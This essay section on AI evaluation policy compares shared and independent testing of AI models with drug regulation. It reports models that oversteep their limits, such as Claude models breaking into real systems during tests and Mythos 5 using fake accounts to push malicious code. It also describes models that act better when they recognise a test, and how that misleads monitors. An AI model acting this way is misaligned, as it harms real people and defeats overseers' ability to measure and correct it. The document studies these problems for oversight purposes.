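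### The case for plural tests

Once everyone knows which test matters, developers can raise their scores without improving their models. Sometimes the test questions end up in the training data. A company can also inflate its scores by accident, by choosing the model versions that do best on the test.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, and each misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations. The developer runs all 20 through a common test of 100 scenarios and releases the version with the fewest failures. The results will differ only by chance, and the best version will fail about five times on average. The developer can then report a failure rate of 5 per cent, half the true figure. Every institute that repeats the same 100 scenarios will also find about five failures, while one that uses 100 scenarios of its own will find about ten.

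Institutes can reduce this problem by keeping questions secret, as the network's guide suggests. But a secret test that ten governments share has many more chances to leak than one that a single institute holds, and a leak would spoil it for all ten.

The other danger is that a fault goes unnoticed because everyone uses the same supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet because of a configuration mistake. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, much as contaminated valsartan reached many drug companies from the same factory.

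Anthropic found the last of these incidents partly because it was preparing evidence for an outsider. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

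Common methods can also bias evaluators towards the developer's results. Under the network's guide, an evaluator should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This can catch configuration errors, which may make a model perform far below its real ability. But evaluators who look for errors only when their results are surprising will tend to find the errors that move their results away from the developer's and miss those that move them closer. An evaluator could avoid this by recording its first results before looking at the developer's, and by checking its set-up with equal care whatever those results are.

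Having each institute use its own tests has drawbacks that supporters sometimes overlook. Ten tests may differ because most of them are bad. An institute that misses a dangerous ability because its own test is weak has gained nothing from being independent. The argument for using different tests is strongest when each institute is competent enough to find dangerous abilities and the institutes compare their results afterwards.

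### Experiments by outside evaluators

A drug regulator that doubts a trial can reanalyse the patients' records, but it can't easily run the trial again. An AI evaluator with access to a model can set up a new experiment in days, change one detail and repeat it a thousand times. This is the largest difference between the two fields. An outside AI evaluator can therefore correct misleading evidence as well as misinterpretations of it, so adding evaluators can do more good than adding drug reviewers who work from the same dossier.

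AISI's investigation of an accident during its own testing is a good example. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

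In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and reran it with variations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly.

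All this took about three months, whereas doctors waited more than two years after olaratumab's approval for the trial that showed it didn't work. AISI's experiments also covered models from several developers, which would have been harder for a single company to do in its own risk report.

Anthropic and AISI studied the same incident in parallel and published on the same day. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. The public learned of this disagreement because each organisation did its own analysis, and it might never have arisen if AISI had only reviewed Anthropic's.

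Evaluators could also measure how far their blind spots overlap. A developer can deliberately train a model with a hidden fault and ask several institutes to look for it. Suppose it plants 100 faults in different models and two institutes each find 80. About four faults will escape both institutes if their misses are unrelated, but as many as 20 could if they use the same methods. Measuring this overlap is very difficult in drug review, because a company could hardly give patients a deliberately defective medicine to see whether regulators noticed.

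An evaluator's freedom to experiment depends on access, which the developer usually provides. An institute may get a few days with an early version of the model, which the company may change before release. An evaluator that can study only the model's answers will also learn less than one that can examine its internal workings or training.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a drug, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. The clue might be an implausible company name in the task or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. If the model then behaves differently, evaluators that use recognisable tests can all get the same wrong answer, even if each writes its own questions.

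Newer models notice more often that they might be in a test. In a test described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected.

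The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, which needn't change what it does. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on decisions with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated audits, these readings linked awareness of a test to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that the company barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

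*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task they could complete by cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the result very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment.

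If the effect is real, repeating a test won't remove it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96 per cent of tests. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent of runs. Five institutes that each ran 200 tests would find about two cases between them and estimate the risk at a twenty-fifth of its true size. Another five institutes would make the estimate more precise, but no closer to 5 per cent. This error in the evidence affects evaluators who gather their own as well as those who rely on the company's.

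Evaluators also cannot correct for test awareness by adjusting scores by a fixed amount, because a model's belief that it is in a test can make its score too good or too bad. Fable 5.2 seems to have behaved better when it knew it was in a test, but Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated. Good behaviour in an obvious test deserves more suspicion, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasoned that the situation was a simulation.

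In a related case from the car industry, Volkswagen wrote software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Its diesel cars passed official tests in many countries for years. Researchers in West Virginia found very high emissions when they put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Another laboratory running the standard test would probably have passed the cars again. An AI model can learn to recognise tests as it becomes more capable in general, so nobody has to plan the deception.

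To rely less on artificial tests, evaluators can copy tasks from real use or search records of what models did for customers, much as drug regulators use health records after approval. They can also compare how a model behaves in tests it seems to recognise and in tests it doesn't. Institutes are more likely to find an approach that works if they try different ones than if they all improve the same artificial test, although a capable enough model might recognise that it is being tested under several of them.

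### What METR learned from withheld evidence

Developers also leave things out of their public reports. Some omissions are justified, since details about weapons or security could help criminals and details about training could help competitors. But with these details missing, outside readers may be judging a summary more reassuring than the full file.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to the internal version of the August risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's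 methods would detect a higher level of risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outside expert could have overrated the monitoring after reading only the published report, and ten such experts would probably have made the same mistake. METR avoided it because it had more evidence, and the FDA may have avoided a similar mistake with Tamiflu for the same reason.

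Both organisations rated the risk as low, so a count of decisions would record this review as agreement, even though their reasons have very different implications for future models. If safeguards keep a model harmless, a more capable successor with the same safeguards may be harmless too, but if the model is harmless mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, that reassurance will no longer hold as models improve.

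METR relied solely on Anthropic's document for this review and describes the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it made no redactions. After the company commented, METR changed only minor points and none of its conclusions.

METR later got much closer access. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and would have no veto over their published risk analysis. Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed with the company on a significant point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed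 Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR had better access, but it couldn't share everything it had seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but other institutes can't check METR's reading of the hidden material, so they can only rely on its assessment or ignore it.

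Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to be a check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. Gyges also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR's willingness to disagree about the warning threshold counts against the charge that it merely endorses the company. But METR has nothing like the legal powers of a drug regulator's inspectors, which don't depend on a company's goodwill.

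### Sharing formats, methods and evidence

Governments that speak of a common evaluation framework may mean several things, and these carry different risks.

| What evaluators share | Example in drug review | Example in AI evaluation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reporting format | The CTD | Model reports under the EU code | A danger with no place in the format goes unreported everywhere |
| Test methods | ICH's rules on cancer studies | The network's guide, and tests that run on Inspect | Every evaluator misses what the method can't detect, and developers train towards it |
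| The evidence itself | The same pivotal trial | A company's risk report, or one outsider's results | A mistake or omission reaches every reader |

A shared format is the safest of these and may make evaluations more independent. If every developer had to state which version of a model it tested, how many attempts it allowed and who ran the test, outsiders could see where the evidence was thin and run their own tests there. The format could also require companies to mark every result produced by an outsider, so that readers wouldn't count it twice. Its main weakness is that people fill in the sections provided and leave out what doesn't fit, though a box for unexpected findings would help a little.

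Shared methods are riskier, but the risk depends on how much the evaluators share. If two institutes use the same scoring rules but different secret questions, a leaked question affects only one of them. If they use the same questions, the same software and the same AI model to mark the answers, they are nearly running one test twice. Under the network's guide, evaluators should score consistently but can adapt their instructions to each model, which leaves room for variety. Running some tests on both Inspect and Moonshot, as members did in 2024, can also expose a fault in either program.

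Sharing evidence is most dangerous when it replaces testing. A country that only reads Anthropic's risk report is one more reader of a document that may be misleading, like a fifth drug agency reviewing the same dossier. The report can be very useful to an institute that also tests the model, because it can show where to look. Shared incident reports are valuable for a similar reason. AISI's account of its accident gave other institutes a behaviour to look for in other companies' models, and withholding it to preserve independence would not have made anyone safer.

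The order of work also matters. Institutes can agree on a scoring method, test a model separately and write down their conclusions before exchanging results. This costs more than a single joint test, and not every institute can afford it for every model. In a network of ten, two or three members could fully evaluate the most capable models, using different questions and staff, while the others check particular risks. The members would still get comparable scores, and they could tell whether they had reached the same conclusions independently.
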